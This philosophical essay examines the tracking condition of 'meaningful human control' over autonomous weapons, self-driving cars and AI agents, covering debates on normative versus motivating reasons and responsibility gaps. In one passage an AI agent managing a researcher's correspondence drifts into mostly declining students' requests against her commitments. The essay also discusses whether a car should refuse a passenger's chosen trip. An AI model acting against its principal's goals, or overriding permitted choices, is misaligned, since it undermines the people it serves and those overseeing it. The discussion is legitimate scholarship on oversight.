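# Can a machine track human reasons? Objections to the tracking condition of meaningful human control

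## What does it mean to say that a machine tracks human reasons?

Meaningful human control is the kind of human control over an autonomous system that grounds moral responsibility for what the system does. In this debate, an autonomous system is a machine that carries out a task without a person steering each step, such as a weapon that selects its own targets once launched or a car that drives itself. *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven, 2018) gives an influential philosophical account of such control, with two conditions. The tracking condition requires the system to respond to the human moral reasons relevant in the circumstances. The tracing condition requires at least one human being to understand the system and their own responsibility for it. It is much less clear what it means for a machine to track a reason than for a thermometer to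 track the temperature of a room.

### Where the phrase comes from

The phrase "meaningful human control" entered the debate on autonomous weapons with *Killer Robots* (2013), a policy paper by Article 36, a British organisation that works for legal limits on weapons. The British government had told Parliament that weapons would always remain under human control. However, its Ministry of Defence had written in 2011 that it would be "only a small technical step" to let an unmanned aircraft fire based on its own sensors, and that this would be legal if the controlling system properly assessed necessity, humanity, distinction and proportionality. Article 36 thought that a promise of human control meant little if it allowed this, since some human always sets some parameters of a weapon's mission. It asked for *meaningful* control over each individual attack. Under its proposal, the people who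 plan an attack need adequate information about the target, the context and the likely effects, a human operator must start the attack by a positive action, and those who assess the information and carry out the attack must answer for the outcome.

Many states quickly embraced the phrase "meaningful human control", and Abbink, Amoroso and colleagues (2024) explain why in *Introduction to meaningful human control of artificially intelligent systems*. A demand for control allows some autonomous functions, whereas a ban on autonomous weapons would not. People without technical training can understand the phrase, and it lets diplomats avoid the old dispute over what "autonomy" means. But the phrase was loose. UNIDIR, the United Nations' institute for disarmament research, noted in 2014 that the words "over individual attacks" tended to be left out as the phrase spread, so one speaker might mean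 control over attacks and another control over weapon systems. The phrase is still in use. In *Autonomous weapons* (2026), a statement of 18 November, the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) warned that states must act now to preserve meaningful human control over the use of force. Three days later, according to ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026), a week of negotiation in Geneva ended with an agreement to continue talks until 2028 and no commitment to binding rules.

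Philosophers wanted a more precise theory of meaningful human control than diplomats needed because of the responsibility gap, which arises when a system causes harm and no one can rightly be held responsible, although someone should be. Suppose that an armed drone, once switched on, picks a target and kills civilians by mistake. The operator did not choose the target, the programmer could not foresee the situation, and the commander relied on both of them. Perhaps none of them deserves full blame, but the deaths are not bad luck like those from a lightning strike, because people built the drone and sent it.

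Putting a person "in the loop" does not close the gap. An operator who presses a button by reflex whenever a light goes on causes the attack, but lacks the information and options that would make it his decision. Naming an officer who must take the blame would not help either. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven point out that criminal responsibility usually requires knowledge, intention, capacity and opportunity, so convicting someone without them would be unfair, and courts would find it hard to do. The debate needed an account of the relation between a person and a machine that makes it fair to hold the person responsible.

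### Guidance control

Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven looked for this account in the literature on free will. Libertarians believe that moral responsibility requires a special human power to escape the influence of causes. Free will sceptics believe that nobody has such a power and that nobody is ever responsible for anything. Compatibilists hold that a person can be responsible for an action that has causes, like any other event, provided the causes are of the right kind. For Hobbes and Hume, it was enough that the action came from the person's own desires and character and not from coercion. But a person with a serious mental disorder also acts from desires, so recent compatibilists also require a capacity for rational control. This view suits the problem of autonomous systems because it does not imply that responsibility disappears as soon as people hand a decision to a machine.

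They borrow a theory that John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza set out in *Responsibility and Control* (1998), using it as a starting point and taking no side in the wider debate over free will. According to Fischer and Ravizza, a person is morally responsible for an action only if she has *guidance control* over it. The mechanism that leads to the action, ordinarily her practical reasoning, must be her own and must be moderately responsive to reasons.

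A woman at her window sees a stranger collapse in the street and goes down to help. She recognises a reason and acts on it. She would have stayed inside if the stranger had only bent down to tie a shoe, and if her own child had been choking in the next room, she would have gone there instead. She has guidance control over her conduct. An agoraphobic man who sees the same collapse knows that he could help without serious risk and accepts that he ought to, but his fear keeps him indoors. He recognises the reason but fails to act on it, and he would fail again if the reason were stronger. Fischer and Ravizza treat potent drugs, brain lesions, addiction and coercive threats in the same way, as factors that bypass a person's reasoning or leave it too unresponsive.

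The standard is only moderate responsiveness because nobody responds to every good reason. A mechanism is moderately responsive if it would recognise strong reasons, and lead to the right action, in a sufficiently broad range of circumstances. Saying what the woman would have done in other circumstances describes a disposition that her reasoning actually has, much as a glass is fragile even if nobody ever drops it. It does not imply that she could have brought those circumstances about.

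The requirement that the mechanism be the agent's own covers cases such as brainwashing, in which a person may respond to reasons with great subtlety but through a mechanism that someone else installed. For Fischer and Ravizza, a person makes a mechanism her own by taking responsibility for it. This means she sees that her decisions affect the world and that others may praise or blame her for those effects, and she has proper evidence for both beliefs. Someone who knowingly settles an important matter by tossing a coin cannot avoid responsibility by pointing to the coin toss.

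Fischer and Ravizza had in mind mechanisms inside one person's head. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven broaden the idea, drawing on philosophers who hold that human thinking extends into tools and surroundings. If a commander acts through a drone, the drone is part of her decision-making mechanism, and it makes sense to ask whether the whole arrangement responds to reasons. Their "system" therefore includes people and institutions as well as the machine.

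### From knowledge to tracking

To say what responding to reasons amounts to in such an arrangement, they turn to the theory of knowledge, and in particular to Robert Nozick's *Philosophical Explanations* of 1981. Nozick wanted to know what distinguishes knowledge from a belief that merely happens to be both true and justified. On his account a subject S knows a proposition P if four conditions hold:

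1. P is true.
2. S believes that P.
3. If P were not true, S would not believe that P.
4. If P were true, S would believe that P.

Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven explain the list with a tennis match. A viewer watches Federer come close to beating Nadal in the Wimbledon final, then goes to get coffee. While he is away, rain stops play and the BBC shows last year's final, which Federer also won against Nadal. The viewer comes back, sees Federer serve for the match, concludes that Federer is this year's champion and switches off. Play then resumes and Federer does win. The viewer's belief is true and he has good grounds for it, but he does not know that Federer is champion. He would still have believed that Federer had won if Federer had lost, so his belief fails condition 3.

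Conditions 3 and 4 are subjunctive conditionals, statements about what *would* be the case. The plain "if … then" of elementary logic is too weak here, since it counts as true whenever its first half is false. Because Federer did in fact win, "if Federer lost, the viewer does not believe that he won" would be true whatever the viewer believed. Nozick's conditionals concern whether the belief would have changed if the facts had been different, and whether it would have stayed the same if small things had changed while P remained true.

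The same test applies to an instrument. Suppose a commander relies on a sensor system to find out whether children are present at a target. The system tracks that fact when it would report children if any were present, and would report none if there were none. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven do not require perfect reliability, so a probabilistic machine-learning system can qualify, but someone has to decide how reliable it must be for its purpose.

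So far, tracking has been a relation between a belief, or a reading, and a fact. The account defines reasons-responsiveness by the same relation. It requires the system's behaviour to "covary with moral reasons of a human agent", so that if the reasons were different, the behaviour would also be different, and in the right way. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven illustrate tracking with the mercury in a thermometer and an investment fund that follows a stock market. The mercury would stand lower if the room were colder, which is enough for tracking even though the thermometer does not recognise that the room is warm.

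In Fischer and Ravizza's theory, the woman at the window has to recognise a reason as well as act on it. Under the new definition, the people in the system may still recognise the reasons, but the machine need only behave differently when the reasons differ. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven say explicitly that it needs no general capacity for moral understanding. A machine without a conscience might therefore satisfy their condition, but "respond" now means much less than it did in the theory they took it from.

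### Tracking facts, tracking reasons

A system under meaningful human control must keep the human agent's beliefs in line with the relevant facts, and its behaviour must follow that agent's moral reasons. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven call this "dual" tracking. A change in the facts usually changes the reasons too. If the figures near a target turn out to be young men carrying explosives and not children, the system must register the difference and accommodate any change of plan that the difference justifies.

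Detecting a relevant fact and responding to it properly are separate abilities. A weapon might always detect children and still fire. Another might be set to hold its fire when it detects children, but have a camera that mistakes them for bushes. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven retell a story from the Falklands War in which a British ship's defences classed an incoming Exocet missile as friendly because Britain's French allies used that type, although the Argentinians had fired it. The defences detected the missile's make but not that the enemy had fired it, so they could not serve the commanders' reason, which was to stop enemy missiles, whoever had built them. An image classifier made a similar error when it told wolves from huskies by the snow in the background.

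Whether a device tracks something can also depend on who is using it. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven imagine a cockpit gauge that always shows ten per cent more fuel than the tank holds. The gauge tracks the fuel for a crew that knows about the error, but the same gauge does not track it for a new crew that has not been told.

Their tracking condition requires a decision-making system to "demonstrably and verifiably be responsive to the human moral reasons relevant in the circumstances", however many layers of software and machinery lie between a human being and the final effect. The adverbs go beyond Nozick's account by requiring that people be able to show that the system would respond. A system that fails the condition may still be efficient and even serve a worthy goal. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven compare its behaviour to conduct under the influence of a phobia or a drug, which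 the person's mind causes but does not rationally control.

The tracing condition derives from Fischer and Ravizza's requirement that the mechanism be the agent's own. It is named after the way philosophers treat drunk driving: the driver may be unable to control the car at the moment of the crash, but responsibility traces back to an earlier, sober decision to drink. What a system does must likewise be "traceable to a proper moral understanding" on the part of at least one person who designs it or interacts with it. That person must understand, or be in a position to understand, what the system can do and what effects it may have, and also that others "may have legitimate moral reactions toward them" because of it. The same person must meet both demands. Suppose the programmers of a weapon know its limits well but regard its use as the commanders' business, while the commanders accept responsibility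 for its use but overrate what it can do. There is a responsibility gap because no one person has all the necessary understanding, even though the organisation as a whole does.

Article 36 had insisted that a human operator start each attack by a positive action, but neither condition requires this. Article 36 had also objected to the idea that software might solve problems of proportionality, arguing that the law calls for human moral agency. For Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven, a controller need not be close to the effect in time or space. They thought that the robots of 2018 failed to track what the laws of war require and could not tell an ordinary civilian from one who has apparently joined an armed resistance. But they leave open the possibility that a highly autonomous weapon might one day attack without anyone approving the particular attack and still be under meaningful human control.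 That possibility is striking because the phrase "meaningful human control" was first used in a campaign against such weapons. Whether it holds up depends largely on the tracking condition.

### What the definition leaves open

Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven concede that their definition does not fix whose reasons count, except that they must be human. A system need not always respond to its operator to remain under control, provided that it sufficiently tracks the reasons of others along the chain, such as designers, programmers, legislators or policy-makers. Which of these people matter has to be settled case by case.

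The condition also depends on norms, because deciding which reasons are relevant means deciding which rules and values the system ought to follow. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven accept that people will disagree about this. A self-driving car should obey traffic laws and perhaps some of the unwritten conventions among drivers, though probably not one driver's personal interpretation of them. It need not be able to comply with the laws of war. The required degree of responsiveness also varies. A robot in a hospital should react more readily to signs of distress than a robot in a shop. Designers can also satisfy the condition by changing the surroundings instead of the machine. A car that cannot deal safely with cyclists may be under control on a road that keeps cyclists away from it. Two people might therefore agree on the definition, and on every fact about how a car behaves, and still disagree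 about whether the car is under meaningful human control.

A system can be under meaningful human control and still behave badly. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven describe a commander who knows that her weapon cannot comply with the laws of armed conflict and uses it in an unlawful attack to gain an advantage. They judge that the weapon satisfies both conditions, because it responds to her reasons, though they are wrong, and she is plainly to blame. They hold that meaningful human control is necessary but not sufficient for a system to be morally good.

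The verdict on the commander is sensible, but it raises a difficulty for the definition. When Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven discuss traffic, the "relevant" reasons seem to be those that the car ought to follow, but in the commander's case they are simply the reasons she has. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven also officially treat the tracking and tracing conditions as only necessary for control, yet here they conclude that the weapon is under control because it meets them.

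Critics have raised four objections to the tracking condition. First, "reasons" is ambiguous, since it can mean the considerations that really count in favour of an action (normative reasons) or whatever moves a particular person to act (motivating reasons). Second, the condition leaves too much unspecified for anyone to test whether a given system meets it. Third, a thing that is not an agent responds to reasons only metaphorically. Fourth, a system could satisfy the condition without any human controlling it.

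## Which "reasons" is the system supposed to track?

Veluwenkamp (2022), in *Reasons for Meaningful Human Control*, argues that the tracking condition is ambiguous between two senses of "reason". If we ask what a driver's reason is for turning left, we are asking about the driver, but if we ask whether there is any reason to turn left, we are asking about the road, the traffic and where she ought to be going. He thinks that the condition's defenders have mostly picked the wrong sense, and that the right one raises a new problem for them.

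### Facts and states of mind

A *normative reason* is a consideration that really counts in favour of an action. Most philosophers take such reasons to be facts. If a man's grandmother is ill, that is a reason for him to visit her in hospital, even if nobody has told him. A *motivating reason* is the reason for which someone acts. On Donald Davidson's influential 1963 account, it consists of a belief and a desire that together cause the action and make sense of it.

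Veluwenkamp illustrates the difference with a woman called Alida, who takes an umbrella to work because she believes that it will rain and does not want to get wet. That belief and desire are her motivating reason, even if the sky stays clear all day. If it does, she was wrong about the weather and had no normative reason to take the umbrella. People can also be wrong about what counts in favour of what, as Alida would be if she expected a dry Tuesday but thought that Tuesdays call for umbrellas. When people make neither mistake, their motivating and normative reasons match. For example, Alida believes that it will rain, it does, and she acts for a good reason.

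A household robot that tracks Alida's motivating reasons would hand her the umbrella whenever she expects rain, while one that tracks her normative reasons would do so whenever rain is coming. The two robots behave alike as long as Alida reads the forecast correctly, so a designer could easily overlook the difference, which could be fatal if the system were a weapon.

### Intentions, plans and goals

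Mecacci and Santoni de Sio (2019), in *Meaningful human control as reason-responsiveness*, tried to make the tracking condition usable for designers of partly self-driving cars. They count intentions, plans, values and norms as reasons, and order them by how closely each bears on what the car does. For example, a right turn may respond to the driver's intention to leave the motorway, her plan to go home, and her goal of doing well at work the next day. They also include traffic norms and road infrastructure because these reflect the intentions of designers, policy-makers or society.

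Veluwenkamp objects that, strictly speaking, none of these things is a reason. An intention to steer right does not itself count in favour of steering right. If it did, people could give themselves a reason to do anything merely by deciding to do it. He finds the same problem in a 2018 paper on lorry convoys, in which Simeon Calvert and colleagues use "reasons" for any factor that can motivate and explain human behaviour. Steven Umbrello, writing about smart homes in 2020, sometimes equates reasons with intentions, and wants a heating system to vary with its owner's moral *reasoning*. Veluwenkamp thinks it should vary with the owner's *reasons*, since people can reason badly.

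The habit is understandable, because Mecacci and Santoni de Sio took their tools from the philosophy of action, in particular from Elizabeth Anscombe and Michael Bratman, who wanted to explain what people do. A foolish intention explains an action just as well as a wise one does. Fischer and Ravizza instead asked whether a person can respond to the considerations that ought to move her.

Later papers still describe tracking in different ways. Santoni de Sio and colleagues (2022), in *Realising Meaningful Human Control Over Automated Driving Systems*, write of tracking the controllers' intentions or their "reasons" (their quotation marks). *Human-controllable AI* (2025) describes tracking as recognising and executing human moral intentions. In *CARE Drive* (2026), which presents a method for testing AI models that make driving decisions, the system should track the reasons that *justify* a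 decision, which is closer to the normative sense.

Kozlovski (2025), in *Reasons underdetermination in meaningful human control*, suggests that "reasons" works as a placeholder for goals, plans, norms, intentions and values, so that designers can decide which of them matter in a given setting. This loose definition is a fair description of how people use the word, and it may be convenient early in a design project. But it gives no guidance when a driver's intention conflicts with the facts, because the placeholder covers both.

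### What the 2018 paper supports

Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven never say which kind of reason they mean, and their paper contains evidence for both. When they count the commander's unlawful weapon as responsive to her "(wrong) relevant moral reasons", they can only mean motivating reasons. A normative reason can be weak or outweighed, but it cannot be wrong, because by definition it counts in favour of the action.

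The passage about children at the target, by contrast, suggests that reasons are facts. There Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven treat the agents' moral reasons as different simply because the figures are young men with explosives and not children. They don't mention anyone's state of mind. Yet a few lines later they write that a change in the world might "lead to an update" of the agent's moral reasons. A normative reason would not need updating, because the change in the world would already have changed it.

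The motivating reading also makes their requirement of dual tracking easier to understand. If the agent's reasons are themselves facts, tracking reasons adds to tracking facts only the requirement that the system act properly on what it detects.

Anyone who prefers the normative reading still has to explain why the commander is to blame. Her weapon would attack whether or not there were civilians nearby, so its behaviour does not vary with the reasons against attacking. Fischer and Ravizza could blame her because they require only an *ability* to respond to strong reasons, and people who knowingly do wrong usually have it. Since the "system" in the 2018 account includes people, one might count the commander's ability as the system's own. But the tracking condition was supposed to help us assess the autonomous machine, and on this view all the responsiveness lies in her decision to launch,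 as it would if she fired an unguided rocket.

### The addict

Veluwenkamp argues for the normative reading by appealing to the theories of responsibility that the account draws on. On those theories, including Fischer and Ravizza's, someone with an irresistible addiction is not in control of what she does.

Yet a drug addict has motivating reasons, since she wants a high and believes that the drug will give her one, and she acts on them very consistently. If control were responsiveness to motivating reasons, she would have plenty of it. She fails to respond to normative reasons, such as the fact that she would have a better life and more friends if she stopped. Veluwenkamp therefore concludes that the theories must concern normative reasons, and that if meaningful human control owes part of its plausibility to those theories, the tracking condition must concern normative reasons too.

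The argument works against the simplest motivating view, on which any pair of belief and desire counts as a reason, but it is less decisive against more elaborate views. Many addicts want to stop, and Harry Frankfurt, another compatibilist, attributed the unwilling addict's lack of freedom to a conflict between her desire for the drug and her desire not to be moved by it. On such a view, she fails to respond to some of her own motivations, and we can explain this without appealing to facts that count against the drug independently of what she wants. But Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven borrowed a different theory, so a defender who relied on Frankfurt's would have to change the theory on which their account is based.

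Defenders of motivating reasons can also deal with simple mistakes of fact. In 2016 a Tesla on "autopilot" drove into a lorry that its sensors had failed to recognise. The crash killed the Tesla's driver, who had not touched the controls for a long time. Mecacci and Santoni de Sio analyse the crash as a conflict between two of the driver's own intentions. He meant to leave the driving to the car and also to arrive safely, but the car served only the first intention. The driver's own intentions are therefore enough to justify criticising the car. Alida's robot could likewise check the forecast and serve her wish to stay dry, even if she is wrong about the weather.

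Bad ends are harder to deal with than false beliefs. In another example, Mecacci and Santoni de Sio imagine a tired driver, John, who comes upon an accident. He knows he ought to stop and help but does not feel like it, so he accelerates. The car takes over and stops, and a voice orders him to put on his safety vest and offer help. The car is obviously not following John's motives. Mecacci and Santoni de Sio explain its behaviour by a legal duty to rescue, which they would attribute to the lawmakers. On the normative reading, the car might have stopped even in a country without such a law, because injured people needed help.

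### The gambler and the casino

A machine that follows only good reasons may be intolerable to use. Kozlovski imagines a gambling addict who tells his self-driving car to take him to a casino so he can gamble away his child's college fund. Nearly everything counts against the trip, but Kozlovski doubts that the car should refuse. Another passenger wants the car to run over a neighbour's flower bed out of revenge, and here refusing seems entirely sensible. A car that tracked normative reasons and ignored motivating ones might refuse both passengers, and Kozlovski asks how designers are to tell the cases apart.

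Siebert and colleagues (2022) propose one remedy, a "moral operational design domain", which is an explicit moral boundary on what the system deals with. Such a boundary could forbid the car to drive onto lawns except in an emergency, which would protect the neighbour's flowers. It could also exclude the passenger's reasons for choosing a destination from the car's consideration, so the car would still take the gambler where he wants to go.

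A supporter of the normative reading can reply that the gambler is an adult who has decided where to go, which most people think counts strongly against the car's overruling him. In the revenge case the car itself would do the damage, whereas at the casino the damage depends on what the passenger does after he gets out. A car that responded to all the normative reasons might therefore treat the two passengers differently without any special boundary. But it would need to know what people want in order to know what reasons there are, so the two readings are closer in practice than they first appeared. The child's money remains a difficulty, because respect for a man's choices does not obviously extend to letting him spend what he has put aside for someone else.

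The example also conflates two questions. Kozlovski asks what the car ought to do, while Veluwenkamp's argument is about the kind of control that makes someone responsible. The gambler is an addict. If his addiction is irresistible, he lacks guidance control over his gambling, and a car that obeys him cannot give him that control. So it may be right for the car to obey him even though its obedience doesn't make him responsible for losing the money.

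### If good reasons depend on desires

The argument so far assumes that normative reasons are independent of what people want. Reasons internalists, such as Bernard Williams and Mark Schroeder, deny this. They hold that a person has a normative reason to do something only if doing it is suitably related to her motivations. The distinction still holds on this view, because Williams thought that a desire combined with a false belief gives no reason. Someone who wants gin has no reason to drink from a glass that, unknown to him, contains petrol. Alida would therefore still be wrong about her umbrella. But a thoroughly wicked man with no wish to change might have no reason to change, and an addict who cared only about the drug might have no reason to give it up.

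Veluwenkamp discusses this view in a note. Many people find it hard to accept that the wicked man has no reason to be better, so some internalists tie reasons to the motivations people would have under ideal conditions, and add that everyone would then have the same motivations. If they are right, the system should track those ideal motivations, and tracking the actual ones would still be a mistake. Other internalists accept that the wicked man has no reason to be better. Veluwenkamp replies to them only that he has made explicit an assumption about reasons on which the account of meaningful human control depends.

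This concession is significant because, if reasons depend on a person's actual desires, two people in the same situation can have different reasons, and a system could track one person's reasons but not the other's. That possibility matters when deciding who is responsible.

### Can tracking say who is responsible?

The second part of Veluwenkamp's paper uses a distinction that Thomas Nagel introduced in 1970. Suppose every person *p* has a reason to promote whatever fits a certain description. The reason is *agent-relative* if the description mentions *p*, and *agent-neutral* if it does not. "Every person *p* has a reason to help *p*'s mother" is agent-relative, and gives different people different aims. "Every person *p* has a reason to promote happiness" is agent-neutral, and gives everyone the same aim. A son who visits his mother because she is his mother acts on an agent-relative reason.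 If he visits her only because it will produce happiness, he acts on an agent-neutral reason, and would have had as much reason to visit a stranger if that produced as much happiness.

Classical utilitarians hold that all moral reasons are agent-neutral, and so do many other consequentialists. Veluwenkamp argues that they cannot accept the 2018 account as its proponents defend it:

1. An account of meaningful human control should tell us who is responsible if a system causes harm.
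2. The tracking condition plays an important role in attributing responsibility.
3. If all reasons are agent-neutral, the tracking condition cannot play that role.
4. So the account is incompatible with the view that all reasons are agent-neutral.

This would be awkward for a theory meant for engineers and diplomats, who would have to reject a major family of moral theories before they could use it.

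Veluwenkamp bases the claim that the account should identify who is responsible on Robert Sparrow's 2007 argument that armies should not send autonomous weapons to war unless someone can justly be held responsible for the deaths. This involves two questions, whether anyone is responsible and whether we can know who it is. Suppose that a weapon counted as being under control whenever it chose the option with the fewest casualties. If it killed someone unjustly, we could not tell from this definition whom to hold responsible. The demand that the account identify who is responsible seems reasonable, but it applies to the account as a whole, and the tracing condition alone might satisfy it.

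Much therefore depends on whether tracking has a role in attributing responsibility, as its defenders say it does. Mecacci and Santoni de Sio want to identify the people whose reasons a system tracks because this shows who is in control of it and to what extent. Calvert and colleagues call drivers fully responsible for what a vehicle does to the extent that it fully responds to their intentions. According to *Human–machine coordination in mixed traffic as a problem of Meaningful Human Control* (2023), an engineer or policy-maker may count as exercising control, and so be partly responsible, if the tracking condition holds. This view is attractive because it allows such people to be in control without having directly caused anything.

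However, this is doubtful as an account of responsibility. A taxi follows its passenger's plan to go home, and would have gone elsewhere if she had planned to, but she is not responsible if the driver jumps a red light on the way. A defender could answer that jumping the light served no reason of hers. That is true, but in many accidents the harm serves nobody's reasons. The Tesla crash went against the intentions of both the driver and the manufacturer. If responsibility lies with those whose reasons explain the harmful behaviour, tracking identifies the commander who orders an unlawful attack but nobody when a machine goes wrong, which is the main case that made people worry about responsibility gaps.

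The remaining premise holds up well because of how tracking is defined. We can test whether a car tracks the driver's plan or the passenger's by imagining that the driver wants to go home and the passenger wants to go to a bar, and seeing where the car goes. But suppose a child is standing in the road and the reason to spare her is agent-neutral. That reason applies to the operator whenever it applies to the designer, and vice versa, so nothing the car does could reveal whose reason it is tracking. The operator and the designer do have different things to do, since only the operator can brake now, but that is a difference in their positions, which the tracing condition already covers.

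The difficulty goes further than Veluwenkamp takes it. Many opponents of utilitarianism believe that each of us has an agent-relative reason not to kill, which concerns our own killings and not the total number. The operator then has a reason that *he* not kill the child, and the designer has a different reason, that *she* not do so. Both reasons disappear the moment the child leaves the road, so tracking cannot separate them either.

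### Three ways out

Veluwenkamp offers defenders of the account three options. One is to deny that all reasons are agent-neutral. He considers this a drawback because many moral theories, and many non-philosophers, accept some form of consequentialism. He adds that people in this debate often write as if reasons were agent-relative, so perhaps they would not mind. But the example of the car's operator and designer shows that this option may not be enough. Reasons must differ between people in a way that a system's behaviour can reflect, and agent-relative reasons do not always differ in that way.

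They can also say that the system should track motivating reasons. This is compatible with every moral theory, since a mental state always belongs to somebody. Veluwenkamp calls motivating reasons agent-relative by definition, but this is slightly hasty, because not everyone accepts that motivating reasons are mental states, a view Cunningham calls "psychologism". If a motivating reason is instead the consideration that someone acts on, such as that it will rain, two people can share it. Still, each of them has to be moved by it, and one could be moved while the other was not, so this option is still open to them. The drawback, as the case of the addict showed, is that they can no longer appeal to the theories of responsibility that made the account plausible, and will have to find support elsewhere.

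Veluwenkamp's preferred option is to give up the claim that tracking is important for assigning responsibility. The tracking condition would then require only that the system respond to the relevant facts and normative reasons, and those reasons could be agent-neutral. The tracing condition alone would determine who is responsible.

This removes the inconsistency, and it fits the fact that tracking does not identify who is responsible when a machine goes wrong. But it also changes the account. The commander satisfies the tracing condition and is responsible, while her weapon fails the tracking condition because it ignores the reasons against the attack. She is therefore to blame for the actions of a system that is not under meaningful human control, yet Veluwenkamp defines such control as the kind that renders an agent responsible. The account would also have to drop Santoni de Sio and van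 den Hoven's claim that a system may be under meaningful human control while it pursues bad goals, unless perhaps it credited the system with the commander's unused ability to do better. Several people can also satisfy the tracing condition at once, and it contains no rule for dividing responsibility among them.

Verhagen, Neerincx and Tielman (2024), in *Meaningful human control and variable autonomy in human-robot teams for firefighting*, wanted to measure whether firefighters have meaningful control over a robot that hands moral decisions to a human operator. They suggest that, given this option, one could argue for measuring only the tracing condition. But they report Veluwenkamp as having shown that normative reasons *are* agent-neutral, on the ground that a fact for one agent is also a fact for another, when he argued only about what follows *if* they are. The inference is also a bad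 one, because the illness of a man's grandmother is a fact for everybody but gives him a reason to visit her that it does not give a stranger. Zeiser (2024), in *Owning Decisions*, similarly contrasts motivating reasons with "agent-neutral *normative reasons*", and correctly observes that the account does not clearly specify which kind a system should track.

### Reasons that come with a role

Baum, Kiener and colleagues (2026) give the most developed reply to date in *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI*. They accept that the tracked reasons must be normative, but try to show that these reasons can still belong to a particular person. They discuss AI agents, which are programs that carry out long tasks through many small actions without asking for approval each time. In their main example, the head of a research group lets such an agent manage her correspondence. Each time the agent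 declines a meeting, it has a good local reason, such as a full diary, but over a week it mostly turns away students, whose requests tend to arrive at short notice. She is committed to mentoring and, on reflection, would reject this pattern.

That commitment is a normative reason, since it binds her whether or not she feels moved by it. It also binds her specifically as the supervisor of these students. Baum and colleagues propose that such a person write down a "normative agenda" before the agent starts work. The agenda sets out what the agent is for, what it may do, which considerations it must respect and when it must hand a decision back. She revises it after inspecting what the agent has done. Even if a confidentiality rule ultimately rests on agent-neutral reasons, it enters the agenda through her role in an institution, so they describe the reasons in the agenda as "agent-relative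 by construction".

This is convincing for the mentoring commitment but less so for the confidentiality rule, because writing an agent-neutral reason into someone's agenda does not make it a reason for her alone. It does make the *agenda* hers, and the AI agent's behaviour can vary with her agenda and nobody else's. But an agenda can be mistaken, as Baum and colleagues recognise when they ask her to keep revising it. An AI agent that faithfully follows a mistaken agenda tracks what she has laid down, not the normative reasons she was trying to express. Baum and colleagues also base her responsibility for harm on her opportunity to take precautions, whether or not she was at fault, so her responsibility does not depend on tracking alone.

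Baum and colleagues accept that their reply limits the account to cases with a person in a role whose reasons the system tracks. One example is the head of a research group who has her own AI agent. A self-driving car has a passenger, a manufacturer and a licensing authority, each with a different role, and a child in the road gives all three a reason to want the car to stop.

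## Is the condition too open to be met or failed?

Even if everyone accepted Veluwenkamp's view that systems should track normative reasons, an inspector would not know what to check to decide whether a particular self-driving car was under meaningful human control. Critics often attribute this to vagueness, a word people use for several different faults. Only one of these faults could make the tracking condition impossible to meet or fail.

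A road sign that reads "Drive slowly" has a blurred boundary, since at some speeds nobody can say whether a car is going slowly. Drivers can still obey or break it, because 20 km/h is plainly slow and 150 is not. A sign that reads "30 on school days, 50 otherwise" depends on context, but it sets a definite limit every day. If a sign reads "Maximum speed" and gives no number, nobody can obey or break it until someone adds one, and if each driver may choose the number, nobody will ever be fined.

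The tracking condition shows all three signs to some degree. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven call meaningful human control "context- and norm-dependent", and they accept that designers will have to draw a line somewhere on a scale of reliability. Neither admission weakens the condition much, but its unset parameters are a more serious problem. Before anyone can apply the condition, someone has to settle which moral reasons are relevant, whose reasons the system should track, and how responsive to them it must be. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven list these parameters and give examples of how to set them, but they offer no general method.

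The objection is that every verdict depends on these settings. Nearly any system would pass under one choice of settings and fail under another. The commander's unlawful weapon, for example, passes if the relevant reasons are her own and fails if they are the laws of war. A manufacturer could therefore get a favourable verdict on any product by choosing the settings to suit it.

The objection that the condition is too open to be met or failed is a little exaggerated. A weapon that picked its targets at random would fail however the condition was specified, because its behaviour would not vary with anyone's reasons. The requirement that responsiveness be demonstrable also excludes systems that nobody can test. But these limits rule out only the crudest cases, and most disputes are about systems that respond well to some people's reasons and badly to others'.

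Diplomats have had a similar argument about the word "meaningful". Holland Michel (2026), in *Outdated language obscures the risks of autonomous weapons*, complains that some people think meaningful control requires a hand on the trigger, while others would count an engineer programming part of the targeting during development. Masoud Zamani, a lecturer in international law, argues in the Lieber Institute's *How Meaningful is “Meaningful Human Control” in LAWS Regulation?* (2025) that the phrase "meaningful human control" has not yet produced a clear and enforceable standard for lethal autonomous weapon systems (LAWS).

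### How much responsiveness is enough?

The lack of a threshold predates the debate about machines. Fischer and Ravizza required a person's decision-making to be "moderately" responsive to reasons. In *A Problem for Guidance Control*, Todd and Tognazzini (2008) set out the two standards this involves, one for recognising reasons and a lower one for acting on them.

To meet the standard for recognition, a person must be *regularly receptive* to reasons, some of them moral. There must be possible situations in which she has sufficient reason to do something else, the same kind of mechanism is at work in her, and she recognises the reason. These situations must also form an understandable pattern. Todd and Tognazzini imagine someone who buys a concert ticket for $50. She would have recognised that $5 million was too much to pay, so she is receptive to at least one reason against buying. But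 if she would not have recognised that $6 million was too much, her pattern of recognition would make no sense, and we would doubt that she was responsible for buying the ticket.

For action, she need only be *weakly reactive*, which means that in at least one possible situation she recognises a sufficient reason to do otherwise and does otherwise for that reason.

Fischer and Ravizza arrived at this mixture after finding simpler standards either too strict or too lax. If responsibility required people to follow every sufficient reason, nobody would be to blame for acting against her own better judgment. But it is too lax to require only a single situation in which a person sees a reason and follows it. *Reasons-Responsiveness and Moral Responsibility* illustrates this with a shoplifter who meets this weak standard but does not, on that basis, seem responsible for stealing. Fischer and Ravizza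 call this the problem of strange patterns, and their solution is to require an understandable pattern.

Critics have objected to both halves of the revised standard. Fischer and Ravizza defend weak reactivity by claiming that reactivity is "all of a piece", so that anyone who can act on one reason to do otherwise can act on any. The philosopher Alfred Mele thought this condition inadequate, and *Revising Reasons Reactivity* (2014) discusses his objection. The agoraphobic man who watches a stranger collapse in the street illustrates the problem. If he would run outside when his house was on fire, he can react to one reason for leaving, and the theory seems to imply that he could also have reacted to the stranger's need. Yet phobias are on Fischer and Ravizza's own list of excuses. They could answer that a fire would trigger a different mechanism in him, but that answer depends heavily on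 how we count mechanisms.

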